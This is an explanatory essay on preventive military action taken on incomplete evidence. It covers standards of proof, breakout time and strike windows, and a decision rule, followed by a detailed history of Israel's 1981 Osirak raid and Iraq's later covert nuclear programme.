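# Preventive military action on incomplete evidence, from Osirak to Iraq 2003 and after

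## What preventive military action is and how much proof it needs

Preventive military action is a state's use of force against a threat it expects to grow, when no attack is imminent. Suppose a government has photographs of a building going up beside a river in a hostile country. Its analysts think the building probably houses a reactor that will make plutonium for bombs, but they cannot rule out a research reactor or a power station. In about three months the owners will fuel and start the reactor, and after that an air raid could scatter radioactive material over the towns downstream. The analysts cannot settle what the building is for in that time, so the government must either attack on the evidence it has or give up the chance to attack.

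Governments have faced versions of this choice for more than eighty years. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear sites or materials in a state without nuclear weapons, starting with a failed British commando raid on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s, but neither went ahead. The argument about proof is mostly about four cases: Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Israel's strike on Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. The weapons that the 2003 invasion was meant to remove did not exist. The same problem of proof now comes up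 for AI, where some writers expect states to threaten to sabotage rivals' projects.

### Prevention and preemption

RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preventive from preemptive attacks by motive. A preemptive attacker believes the enemy is about to strike and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the balance of forces to shift against it. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of preemption. The Osirak strike and the 2003 invasion of Iraq were both preventive, although the US government at the time of the invasion called both kinds of attack "preemption". The distinction matters legally because international law accepts force against a truly imminent attack but usually does not accept preventive force.

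Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, treats imminence as a rule of thumb that stands in for knowledge. While a state waits, it receives new information and its analysts find mistakes in their earlier inferences. If it strikes years before the expected attack, it loses those chances to discover that it was wrong. Dipert concludes that the earlier a state strikes, the more proof it needs, and that only the harm done by waiting can lower that requirement.

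### Facility, capability and intention

The explosive core of a nuclear weapon is fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a running reactor, and a chemical plant must separate it from the used fuel. Making highly enriched uranium doesn't require a reactor. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Power reactors typically use fuel below 5% and weapons use about 90%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. An older method, which Iraq took up, uses large magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, separating the lighter atoms from the heavier ones.

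The two routes present an attacker with different targets. A reactor is one large building that is hard to hide and starts up on a particular date, whereas centrifuges can be spread across several halls, some underground. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had a single main chokepoint when Israel attacked them, while an attacker would have to hit many sites in Iran.

Evidence about such places may support any of three claims, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. The narrowest claim is that a facility exists and is of a certain kind, such as a reactor. Good photographs can come close to proving this. A wider claim concerns capability, or what the state could build if it chose to. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes capability as a spectrum, with a uranium mine and a small research reactor near the bottom, and large-scale enrichment,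 expertise in the right explosives and suitable missiles near the top. The hardest claim to support is that the government intends to build a weapon.

The dispute over Osirak was about what Iraq meant to do with the building, which everyone agreed was a reactor. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, and it was under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, every successful weapons programme has relied on peaceful nuclear research and production, so the same equipment is consistent with either a civilian or a military aim.

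RAND gives two reasons why intentions are hard to establish. A government may be hiding its plans, in which case better spying helps, or it may not have decided yet, in which case there is no plan to find. The second problem grows the further off the threat is, so it is worst for preventive attacks. In 2025, there was strong evidence of Iran's capability but little of its intention. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in under a week, while US agencies publicly assessed that year that Iran was not building one.

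### Standards of proof and the two kinds of error

The standard of proof is how sure decision-makers must be before acting. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the question stays open. A criminal court sets a high standard and puts the burden on the prosecution, so a missing document helps the accused. If a suspected state must prove it has no weapons, a missing document counts against it, and it may lose even though nobody has found any.

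Decision-makers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is concluding that a weapons programme exists when it does not, and a false negative is missing one that does. Given the same evidence, a lower standard of proof produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. According to the Modern War Institute, a government determined never to miss a bomb cannot wait for a test explosion, so it chooses an earlier stage at which to act. Its intelligence about that stage is uncertain, so it chooses a still earlier one, and eventually it can justify bombing a peaceful energy programme.

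Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a similar result with a formal model. If rivals can see a state's military investments, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming and peace holds. If the state can arm in secret, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. The model also implies that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming, because an effective strike is worth launching on weaker evidence.

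Dipert requires overwhelming evidence of both hostility and the weapons. The state must also have looked seriously for contrary evidence and have reason to think that its sources have usually been right before. Dipert treats failure to persuade friendly states that have their own intelligence services as strong evidence that the standard has not been met. A state can meet this standard and still be wrong, so finding no weapons afterward does not by itself show that the decision was unreasonable.

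Intelligence agencies report their uncertainty as a likelihood and a confidence level, and readers often confuse the two. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines likelihood terms for all US intelligence agencies: "likely" means 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95%, and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. A confidence level of low, moderate or high describes how well the sources and reasoning support the judgment. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

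Even so, likelihood and confidence are not independent. It would be nonsensical, according to the National Intelligence University (2024), for an analyst to think an invasion almost certain but have low confidence in that judgment. The university also found that agencies disagreed about what a confidence level should measure. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, and some added the number of assumptions or the risk of deception. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it. For someone deciding on a strike, likelihood gives the odds, while low confidence means the odds may change a good deal when new evidence comes in. Low confidence is therefore a reason to wait, if there is time and new evidence is likely to come.

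### Breakout time and the strike window

Estimates of how much time is left depend on what they measure. Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to, to produce enough fissile material for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service tracks the American estimates for Iran. The 2015 nuclear agreement was meant to keep breakout time at a year or more. By March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and by May 2025 it was probably less than that. Building a usable weapon would have taken longer. In April 2022 an official estimated about a year for the remaining steps, and in March 2023 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of several months. Breakout estimates also assume that the state would use its declared plants, although the US government at one time thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

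The strike window is the time left in which an attack is feasible. It can close because the target changes, as when a reactor receives its fuel or a plant moves under a mountain. Israel said this was why it had to hit Osirak before the reactor started up. The window can also close because the attacker loses a military advantage. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, reported that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness at the time as a unique opportunity. Such an opportunity passes once the other side rebuilds its defences, regardless of how far its enrichment has progressed.

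How long a government can keep collecting evidence depends on its strike window, the period in which an attack would still work. People often confuse this with breakout time, which is how long the other state would need to produce a bomb's worth of material. Dipert's thought experiment shows the difference. A violent neighbour will get a devastating weapon in a week, but your means of stopping him will be largely useless from tomorrow. You would have to act today, even though he won't have the weapon for a week. A strike window can also stay open long after breakout time has become short. American officials put Iran's breakout time at about a week from early 2022, but attackers could still reach the enrichment plants in June 2025, when Israel and the United States first bombed them.

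### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation combines the odds, the two errors and the deadline. Let *p* be the probability that the programme is real. Let *F* be the harm from striking when there is no programme, and *M* the harm from missing a real one. Let *q* be the chance that waiting reveals whether the programme is real while a strike is still possible. Assume for now that a strike on a real programme always works and does no harm, and that a government that waits without getting an answer does not strike.

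| | Programme is real | Target is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | no cost | *F* |
| Wait | *M*, unless the answer comes in time | no cost |

Acting now goes wrong only if the target is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Waiting goes wrong only if the programme is real and the answer does not come in time, so its expected cost is *p*(1 − *q*)*M*. Acting is better when the first figure is smaller than the second, and rearranging gives:

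*p* > *F* / (*F* + (1 − *q*)*M*)

Suppose that missing a real programme is three times as bad as striking an innocent target, so that *F* = 1 and *M* = 3. If waiting has a 90% chance of settling the matter (*q* = 0.9), the government should strike only when *p* is above 77%. The threshold falls to 40% at *q* = 0.5, and to 25% when there is no chance of learning more in time. A government that thinks the programme is 60% likely to be real should therefore wait in the first case and strike in the other two, even though its evidence is the same. When there is no chance of learning more, the rule permits strikes at just above 25%, where about three in four would hit innocent targets.

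*M* is the harm expected from letting a real programme go ahead, not the harm from a nuclear attack, so it has to allow for the chance that the owner never uses the bomb. Dipert recalls that in 1953 Eisenhower, unlike nearly all his advisers, correctly believed that the United States could deter the Soviet Union. A decision-maker who believes in deterrence will put *M* much lower than one who does not.

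Earlier writers used most of these elements. RAND weighs the certainty of an enemy attack against the advantage of striking first, and remarks that at 50-50 odds a first strike is as likely to make things worse as better. That is true, but the harm and the benefit may differ greatly in size, and *F* and *M* account for that difference. The judge Richard Posner argued in 2004 that a rational decision for war compares costs and benefits, and gave an example with a 0.5 probability of a future attack. Healy (2004), in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold*, found Posner's analysis so crude that he suspected a hoax.

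Healy's suspicion of invented numbers is somewhat justified here too. *M* is a guess about a future that may never come, and a large enough guess will justify almost anything. If *M* is 99 times *F* and there is no time to learn more, the threshold is 1%. Dipert's formula multiplies the probability of attack, the harm and the danger of waiting, but it also sets a minimum for each, so an enormous harm cannot make up for a negligible probability. The rule above has no such minimums, and it is only as good as the estimate of *q*. A government that wrongly believes its last chance is about to pass will lower its threshold from 77% to 25% without having learned anything about the target.

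### What the rule leaves out

Strikes can fail. If a strike on a real programme works only half the time, whether it is launched now or later, acting early brings only half the benefit, and the three thresholds rise from 77, 40 and 25% to 87, 57 and 40%. The chance of success depends heavily on the target. In both 1981 and 2007, Israel had one building to destroy and knew where it was.

Retaliation can harm the attacker even when it is right about the programme. Fuhrmann cites fear of the military consequences as one reason the United States did not bomb China in the 1960s or North Korea in 1994, and notes that Iran might respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. Such risks raise the threshold of proof further, though nobody can say very precisely beforehand by how much.

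The rule also treats the strike as the end of the matter, but the target may rebuild in secret. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) pointed to lingering uncertainty about their results and warned of further Israeli strikes unless diplomacy produced a solution. A second round began in February 2026. International inspectors had left Iran by then. In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the status of the nuclear programme as unclear, so whoever decides on a third round will know less about the target than the governments that ordered the first.

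## Israel's decision to bomb the Osirak reactor in 1981

On Sunday 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed a nearly finished research reactor at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. The attack took less than two minutes, destroyed the reactor before it had run, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The French had named the reactor Osirak, combining Iraq with Osiris, the reactor it was modelled on. Israel's government announced that Iraq had meant to use it to make atomic bombs. Six months earlier, American officials had told the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, that they had no hard evidence of this. American and Israeli experts nevertheless agreed on most of the technical facts.

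### What Iraq bought

In 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that France had used to make plutonium for its own weapons. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, it would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to sell Iraq an Osiris reactor and a much smaller companion reactor, Isis. Engineers use an Osiris to test how fuels and materials for power stations withstand intense radiation. It makes plutonium less efficiently than a gas-graphite reactor, but its fuel was a worry because it was 93% uranium-235 and therefore usable in a bomb.

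Italy supplied the laboratories. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment written after the strike, lists a radiochemistry laboratory finished in 1978 and contracts for four more facilities, including one to make reactor fuel. Italy also supplied hot cells, which are shielded rooms where technicians can handle radioactive material and, in principle, separate plutonium from it.

Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, said in September 1975 that the French deal was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", whatever its declared purpose. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) also quotes an Iraqi newspaper's report that Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, responded to Iran's 1980 attempt to bomb the reactor. Aziz reportedly told the Iranians that they need not fear it because Iraq intended to use it against Israel. Israel's government attributed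 much the same remark to Saddam.

These statements were the most direct public evidence of intention. They carry some weight, but a politician who wants to lead the Arab world has reasons to talk about an Arab bomb whether or not his scientists are building one. Reiter reports better evidence, a direct order from Saddam to his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon. But this comes from a 2000 memoir by the Iraqi physicist Khidhir Hamza, whom several people who knew the programme have accused of exaggeration or worse.

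### Diplomacy and sabotage

Israel spent seven years trying to stop the project by other means, according to Ford, who lists about a dozen approaches to France between April 1975 and January 1981. France answered most of them by saying that the reactor was for peaceful purposes. In the most practical request, made in 1977 and again in 1978, Israel's ambassador asked France to send Iraq a substitute fuel called Caramel, which French engineers were developing. Caramel was enriched to only about 7%, too low for direct use in a bomb. French ministers answered that it was untested and that Iraq had not agreed to it. Israel also appealed to Italy, West Germany and the United States, and in July 1980 its cabinet began a press campaign.

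Some of the pressure was violent. In April 1979 a bomb damaged the reactor cores in a warehouse on France's Mediterranean coast shortly before they were due to leave for Iraq. In June 1980 someone murdered Yehia al-Meshad, an Egyptian scientist working for Iraq, in a Paris hotel. That August, bombs went off at the Italian contractor's offices and foreign technicians received threatening letters. Ford cautions that some of this may not have been Israel's doing. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, attributes the sabotage and the assassination to Israel without qualification in an introduction to declassified documents reprinted as Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

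*Operation Opera*, an account in Israel Defense by the former Israeli intelligence analyst Rafael Ofek, adds that Israel sent messages to Saddam after the explosion, hoping to delay the shipment further. Ofek thinks the delay was important because it gave the United States time to deliver the F-16s that later carried out the raid.

### How much plutonium the reactor could make

To make plutonium in such a reactor, operators would add natural uranium where neutrons can strike it. Reiter collects four estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so the last column below gives the minimum time Osirak would have had to run to produce enough for one, calculated from each estimate.

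| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |

The reactor's design was well known, so the eightfold disagreement may have arisen partly because the estimators assumed different methods. The CIA's figure of 1 kg assumed that Iraq would put uranium only in the vacant positions inside the core. The same analysts thought output could reach 10 kg a year, more than Israel's estimate, if Iraq also surrounded the core with a blanket of uranium. But they strongly believed that Iraq could hardly build a blanket without the French or the inspectors noticing. Iraq would also have needed about six loads of French fuel instead of the normal three or four. If the estimates differed because of the blanket, the disagreement was partly about what Iraq could hide.

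The Israeli government could not have used two of the four figures in 1981. The CIA's dates from two years after the raid, and Iraq's own estimate, made in late 1979, was internal. However, the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979), a joint memorandum with other agencies, judged that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would take at least two years of running the reactor around the clock, and that Iraq could not do it secretly.

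The memorandum also covers a quicker route, in which Iraq would seize the French fuel and make a bomb from its uranium, possibly by 1981 and more probably by 1983 or 1984. This would have meant openly breaking or ending safeguards, so the analysts expected it only as a last resort. France limited the risk by sending only about 12 kg in 1980, roughly one load. It also took secret precautions, which it described to American officials. For example, it irradiated the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle and harder to turn into a weapon. The National Security Archive could not establish whether France ever told the Israelis about them.

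### Whether anyone would have noticed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit Osirak once or twice a month, and would probably have installed cameras in the reactor pool. French technicians were always on site and sent daily reports to France. Iraq had agreed to let them stay until 1989.

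According to Reiter, the operators would have had to make about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool to produce enough plutonium for one weapon. Each rod was about a metre long and weighed up to 20 kg. The operators would also have had to shut the reactor down, rearrange its core, falsify the records and ask France for unusual amounts of fuel. France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Reiter concludes that inspection would probably have prevented any substantial diversion. IAEA officials and two American physicists reached the same conclusion.

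There were reasons to doubt that inspections would have caught a weapons program. Iraq kept inspectors out for some months after the Iranian air raid of September 1980, saying the site was unsafe. In January 1981 it imposed a wartime blackout, and another could have made the monitoring cameras useless. In *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector*, a former IAEA inspector complained that the agency had to give notice of its visits and had limited authority, and that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976. In the Senate, Alan Cranston cited internal IAEA documents and said that the reactor could have made plutonium for up to three bombs a year and that inspectors would probably have missed it, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three*.

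Reiter argues that the critics focused on the inspectors and overlooked the French technicians, some of whom stayed on during the 1980 interruption and had access to the fuel. The IAEA later accounted for all of it. This is a good answer to the charge that Iraq could have cheated in secret, but it is less convincing as a reason for Israel to relax. Israel would have had to rely on France to report what it saw and cut off a customer that supplied it with oil, and Begin had no confidence that France would do so.

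### The Lewis cable

The best single record of the dispute is a secret cable that Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador in Tel Aviv, sent to Secretary of State Alexander Haig two days after the raid. Ronald Reagan had replaced Jimmy Carter as president in January, and Lewis suspected that the new administration did not know how often Begin had warned its predecessor. He therefore reviewed the history of those warnings in the cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis, 1981).

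On 17 July 1980, Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin, at home recovering from a hospital stay, summoned US ambassador Samuel Lewis and spent the whole meeting on the reactor. He asked Carter to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq before it was "too late". Lewis told Washington that unless French policy changed, Israel would feel compelled to act alone, possibly within six months and possibly from the air. In August Lewis brought a reassuring reply from Washington, but Begin answered that Israel did not intend to rely on promises. By late September the US embassy thought an Israeli raid was near. On 30 September, however, two Iranian aircraft attacked the site, achieving little except to make the foreign technicians flee. Lewis believed that Israel had planned a strike for about that time and called it off because the technicians' departure had stopped the work.

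On 17 December 1980, Lewis formally briefed Begin. He said that Washington had "no hard evidence" that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but that the programme was larger and faster than Iraq's apparent needs required, and that American officials believed Iraq wanted the option of building weapons later. He added that hasty action against the reactor would badly damage the prospects for peace in the Middle East. He also noted that the two countries' experts agreed about the state of Iraqi technology and differed only slightly about the date after which Iraq could explode a device.

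The American position was by then more than a year old. In the 1979 memorandum, the CIA and its partners found no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, and they called their judgments largely speculative because the evidence was fragmentary and mostly ambiguous. Many of Iraq's purchases suggested an interest in weapons, but most also fitted its declared aim of no longer depending on foreign nuclear suppliers. The analysts did not expect Iraq to try to build a weapon before the late 1980s.

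As far as the cable shows, Begin acted because he required less proof than the Americans, not because his experts knew something the Americans had missed. In Lewis's account, Begin's premise was that an Iraqi *capability* to make nuclear weapons would become an unacceptable risk to Israel within one to three years. Someone who accepts that premise can judge the threat by the size of the programme and the character of the leader who controlled it, without evidence of a decision to build a bomb.

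After the December briefing, Lewis asked for authority to update Begin every two or three months, warning that Washington would otherwise lose what influence it had over an Israeli attack. The White House already had reservations about keeping Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not discover, and the talks lapsed. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* infers from the cable that the Reagan administration could have predicted the raid and might have prevented it. The first claim seems safer, since Lewis wrote that the talks had left him in no doubt that Israel would destroy the reactor before it started operating.

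### The "hot" reactor

Begin's deadline was the reactor's start-up. A reactor is "hot" once its uranium fuel has been running and contains intensely radioactive waste products. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) gave two possible start-up dates from its intelligence, the beginning of July or of September 1981. The government argued that bombing a hot reactor would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens of thousands of people, and that no Israeli government could have considered it. Ofek confirms that Israeli military intelligence had issued a bulletin saying it expected the reactor to be hot by July, and says that the leaders worried about political damage to Israel as well as the moral question.

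The National Security Archive notes that the start-up date is still disputed. Lewis, who was not defending the raid, understood that American experts agreed with the Israelis that the reactor could run as soon as the remaining fuel arrived and was installed. He therefore found Begin's claim of a very narrow window credible, "once you accept his premise".

The deadline marked the end of the window for a strike and had little to do with when Iraq might have a bomb. Even on Israel's estimate of 8 kg of plutonium a year, Iraq would have had to run the reactor for most of a year to make enough for a bomb, then separate the plutonium and build the weapon. On the other estimates, it was years away. The start-up date was a good reason not to delay a strike until autumn, but it was not evidence that Iraq was going to make weapons.

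The start-up date also made it nearly impossible to learn more in time. The strongest evidence of diversion would have been unusual fuel orders, odd shutdowns and rods moving in and out of the pool, which could appear only once the reactor was running. In the decision rule set out earlier, *q*, the chance of getting an answer while a strike is still possible, was therefore close to zero, which lowers the proof required. But the monitoring that would have supplied the evidence would also have reduced *M*, the harm from leaving a real programme alone, because France could have stopped supplying fuel. French policy was also changing under François Mitterrand, who was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports, and who had become president in May 1981, less than a month before the raid.

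### Dissent and the election

Israel's leaders were divided over the raid. *Attack*, Time's report on it, named the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the ministers of the interior and education as opponents who feared for relations with the United States. The heads of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and of military intelligence also opposed it, even though both services had spent years collecting the evidence. In early 1980 the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, had suspended preparations. He resigned that May and Begin took over the ministry himself, which in Ford's view reduced the dissent that the cabinet heard.

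Begin got approval for the raid in October 1980 and ran the operation personally, setting five different dates for it. Most of the cabinet didn't learn that the raid was happening until 5 p.m. on the day, after an urgent summons to Begin's residence, according to Kroeger's *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (1981).

The raid came three weeks before an Israeli election. Shimon Peres, the opposition Labor leader, accused Begin's government of bending national affairs "to suit party aims". Begin's Likud party won. Lewis thought that electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and that Begin may also have wanted to frighten Syria into removing its missiles from Lebanon. The months of earlier planning are evidence that Begin did not invent the raid for the campaign. The election may still have affected the timing, but its effect is hard to separate from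 that of the reactor's schedule. If Begin had lost, the decision would have passed to Peres, so Begin faced a political deadline at almost the same time as the technical one.

### The secret chamber

In public, the Israeli government showed none of the uncertainty that Lewis had conveyed to Begin. In its statement of 9 June, it cited sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" for the claim that Iraq had designed the reactor to produce bombs. It also said that no foreign experts had been hurt, because Israel had correctly assumed that they would be away on a Sunday. In fact, the raid had killed a French engineer. Ofek recalls that an Israeli intelligence officer had analysed telephone traffic from the site and found some activity on Sundays but almost none on Fridays and Saturdays.

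The next day, Begin made a stronger claim, that Iraq had intended to make its bombs in a secret installation 132 feet beneath the reactor, unknown to the inspectors. The day after that, he changed the depth to 13.2 feet. The IAEA and the French designers denied that there was a secret room at either depth, and pointed out that French engineers had supervised the construction throughout. Time magazine wrote that Begin was probably describing a sealed chamber where physicists run experiments with neutrons from the reactor.

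Reiter notes that Iraq could have made some plutonium in the neutron hall below the reactor, though less efficiently than in the core. But this would have been another possible use of known equipment, whereas the claimed hidden bomb factory would have been evidence of Iraq's intent, the part of the case that Israel could not prove.

### The reaction and the Begin doctrine

On 19 June 1981, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487*, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The resolution noted that Iraq, unlike Israel, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the IAEA had testified that its safeguards in Iraq were working satisfactorily. It called the raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, asked Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under inspection, and considered Iraq entitled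 to redress.

The resolution imposed no sanctions. Haig had proposed that Washington condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", and Reagan approved the plan on 12 June, according to documents summarised in the University of Maryland's *The Osirak Air Raid*. The United States suspended F-16 deliveries but resumed them within a few months.

American intelligence agencies were more concerned about the raid's effect on inspections. The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq* (1981) reported that most IAEA members had thought the safeguards on Iraq sufficient, whereas Israel called them a sham to justify the raid. Safeguards could not physically stop a country from building a bomb. According to the paper, they were valuable because they increased the political consequences of deciding to build one, and Israel's public denunciation of them was likely to weaken that effect.

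Begin's government turned its justification for the strike into a general policy, now known as the Begin doctrine. It declared that under no circumstances would Israel allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against its people. Writers state the doctrine differently, which affects what Israel must prove. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, an opinion article defending the policy, describes it as a refusal to let an avowed enemy develop nuclear weapons. In Ford's version, Israel will not permit a hostile neighbour to build a *reactor* that threatens its survival, so Israel need only show that the reactor is dangerous and its owner hostile, not that there is a weapons programme. Iraq was plainly hostile, but even the danger of Osirak was disputed, since France said that the reactor's design and French precautions ruled out any use for weapons.

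Israel defends the doctrine mainly by pointing to how much the country could lose. Ford describes Israel as about 220 miles long and 45 miles across at its widest, with neighbours that outnumbered its population by more than ten to one. Iraq had fought in the Arab wars against Israel and, unlike the other Arab combatants, had never signed an armistice. Israeli leaders doubted that mutual deterrence, as practised by the United States and the Soviet Union, could work against Saddam. Ford also cites Saddam's use of chemical weapons, but most of that came after 1981 and could not have influenced the decision.

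This is a serious argument for requiring less proof than a court would. But it depends on a successful strike removing the danger, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened the effort to build one. Israel kept the doctrine, and in 2007 it faced a similar deadline over another unfinished reactor, in Syria.

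## What the Osirak strike achieved and the Iraqi programme that intelligence missed

The Israeli raid of June 1981 destroyed the Osirak reactor, and Iraq never rebuilt it. But over the next ten years Iraq ran a much larger effort to secretly enrich uranium for a bomb. Foreign intelligence services and inspectors learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The raid may have both slowed Iraq down and provoked the secret effort.

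### Whether the strike bought time

In September 1990, a month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, Israeli leaders credited the raid with keeping nuclear weapons from Saddam Hussein, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Israeli specialists thought Osirak would otherwise have made enough plutonium for weapons by then. Reiter found the same belief among senior American officials. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years.

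Reiter considers a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett the best case for this view. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. He added that enrichment used up resources Iraq might have spent on secret plutonium reactors, and that the raid drew attention that made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Iraq had no bomb by 1991, which he took as proof that the strike had worked.

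Reiter disputes each step. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even Israel's estimate. Iraq did begin a secret reactor project, but only in 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak. The project, which was to use parts salvaged from the wreck, never got past theoretical studies. Iraq also had little trouble buying nuclear technology abroad. It obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and a magnetic separation plant from a Yugoslav firm. Reiter also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several bomb design problems that arise whether the material is plutonium or enriched uranium. Iraq would therefore probably have had no weapon by 1991 even without the raid, so the lack of one is poor evidence that the raid succeeded.

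Reiter's argument relies heavily on the claim that inspectors and French technicians would have stopped any cheating at Osirak, but one later discovery counts against this. In July 1991 Iraq admitted that it had irradiated material in its safeguarded, Soviet-supplied research reactor and secretly separated plutonium from that material. Iraq recovered about 5 grams, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* (1998), the Federation of American Scientists' digest of inspection reports. So Iraq had cheated at an inspected site without being caught, but the amount was a thousandth of what a bomb needs. Making kilograms at Osirak would have been much harder to hide.

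Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The evidence includes interviews with Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion. A passage quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (2012) describes Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor free of inspections.

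Saddam was already interested in a bomb before the 1981 raid. According to the Arms Control Association, captured Iraqi records show him repeatedly telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. The raid seems to have turned that wish into an organised programme. The delay it caused is harder to judge, because the plutonium route Iraq lost would have required either using Osirak undetected or getting another reactor, which nobody had agreed to sell it.

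On 17 August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the Osirak raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in nuclear weapons, according to declassified files cited in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021).

### How far to trust the Iraqi scientists

The claim that the raid triggered the programme rests largely on the testimony of the people who ran it. Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, was in detention when the raid took place. In his memoir he recalls that Saddam brought him back to work in September 1981 and told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), Jafar also told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead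 without the attack. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) found that the scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days after the raid.

Their agreement carries some weight because they contradict one another on much else. But they also have a motive to present the programme as a response to Israeli aggression, since the alternative is that Iraq had always planned to break its treaty promises. Albright, who took part in the inspections, notes that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment methods before the raid. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of when the leadership committed to the programme than of why.

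The figures most often quoted for the programme's growth should also be treated with caution. Reiter writes that it went from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These numbers come from Jafar's memoir and a February 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, the physicist whose reliability several colleagues dispute. The CIA gave some support to the figure of 7,000 in 1993, when it told Congress that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The $10 billion figure is less well supported. Albright says only that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on enrichment, which it attempted by at least five methods.

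However, Hamza has also said that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 if Israel had not attacked. Reiter objects that this would have required a small team to solve problems that a workforce more than fifteen times larger had not solved by 1991.

### What the CIA concluded in 1983

In June 1983, two years after the raid, CIA analysts wrote in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that they still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program in Iraq". By then, Jafar's new office had been working on enrichment for about a year and a half. It had chosen magnetic separation as its main method and aimed to build production units that could each make 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

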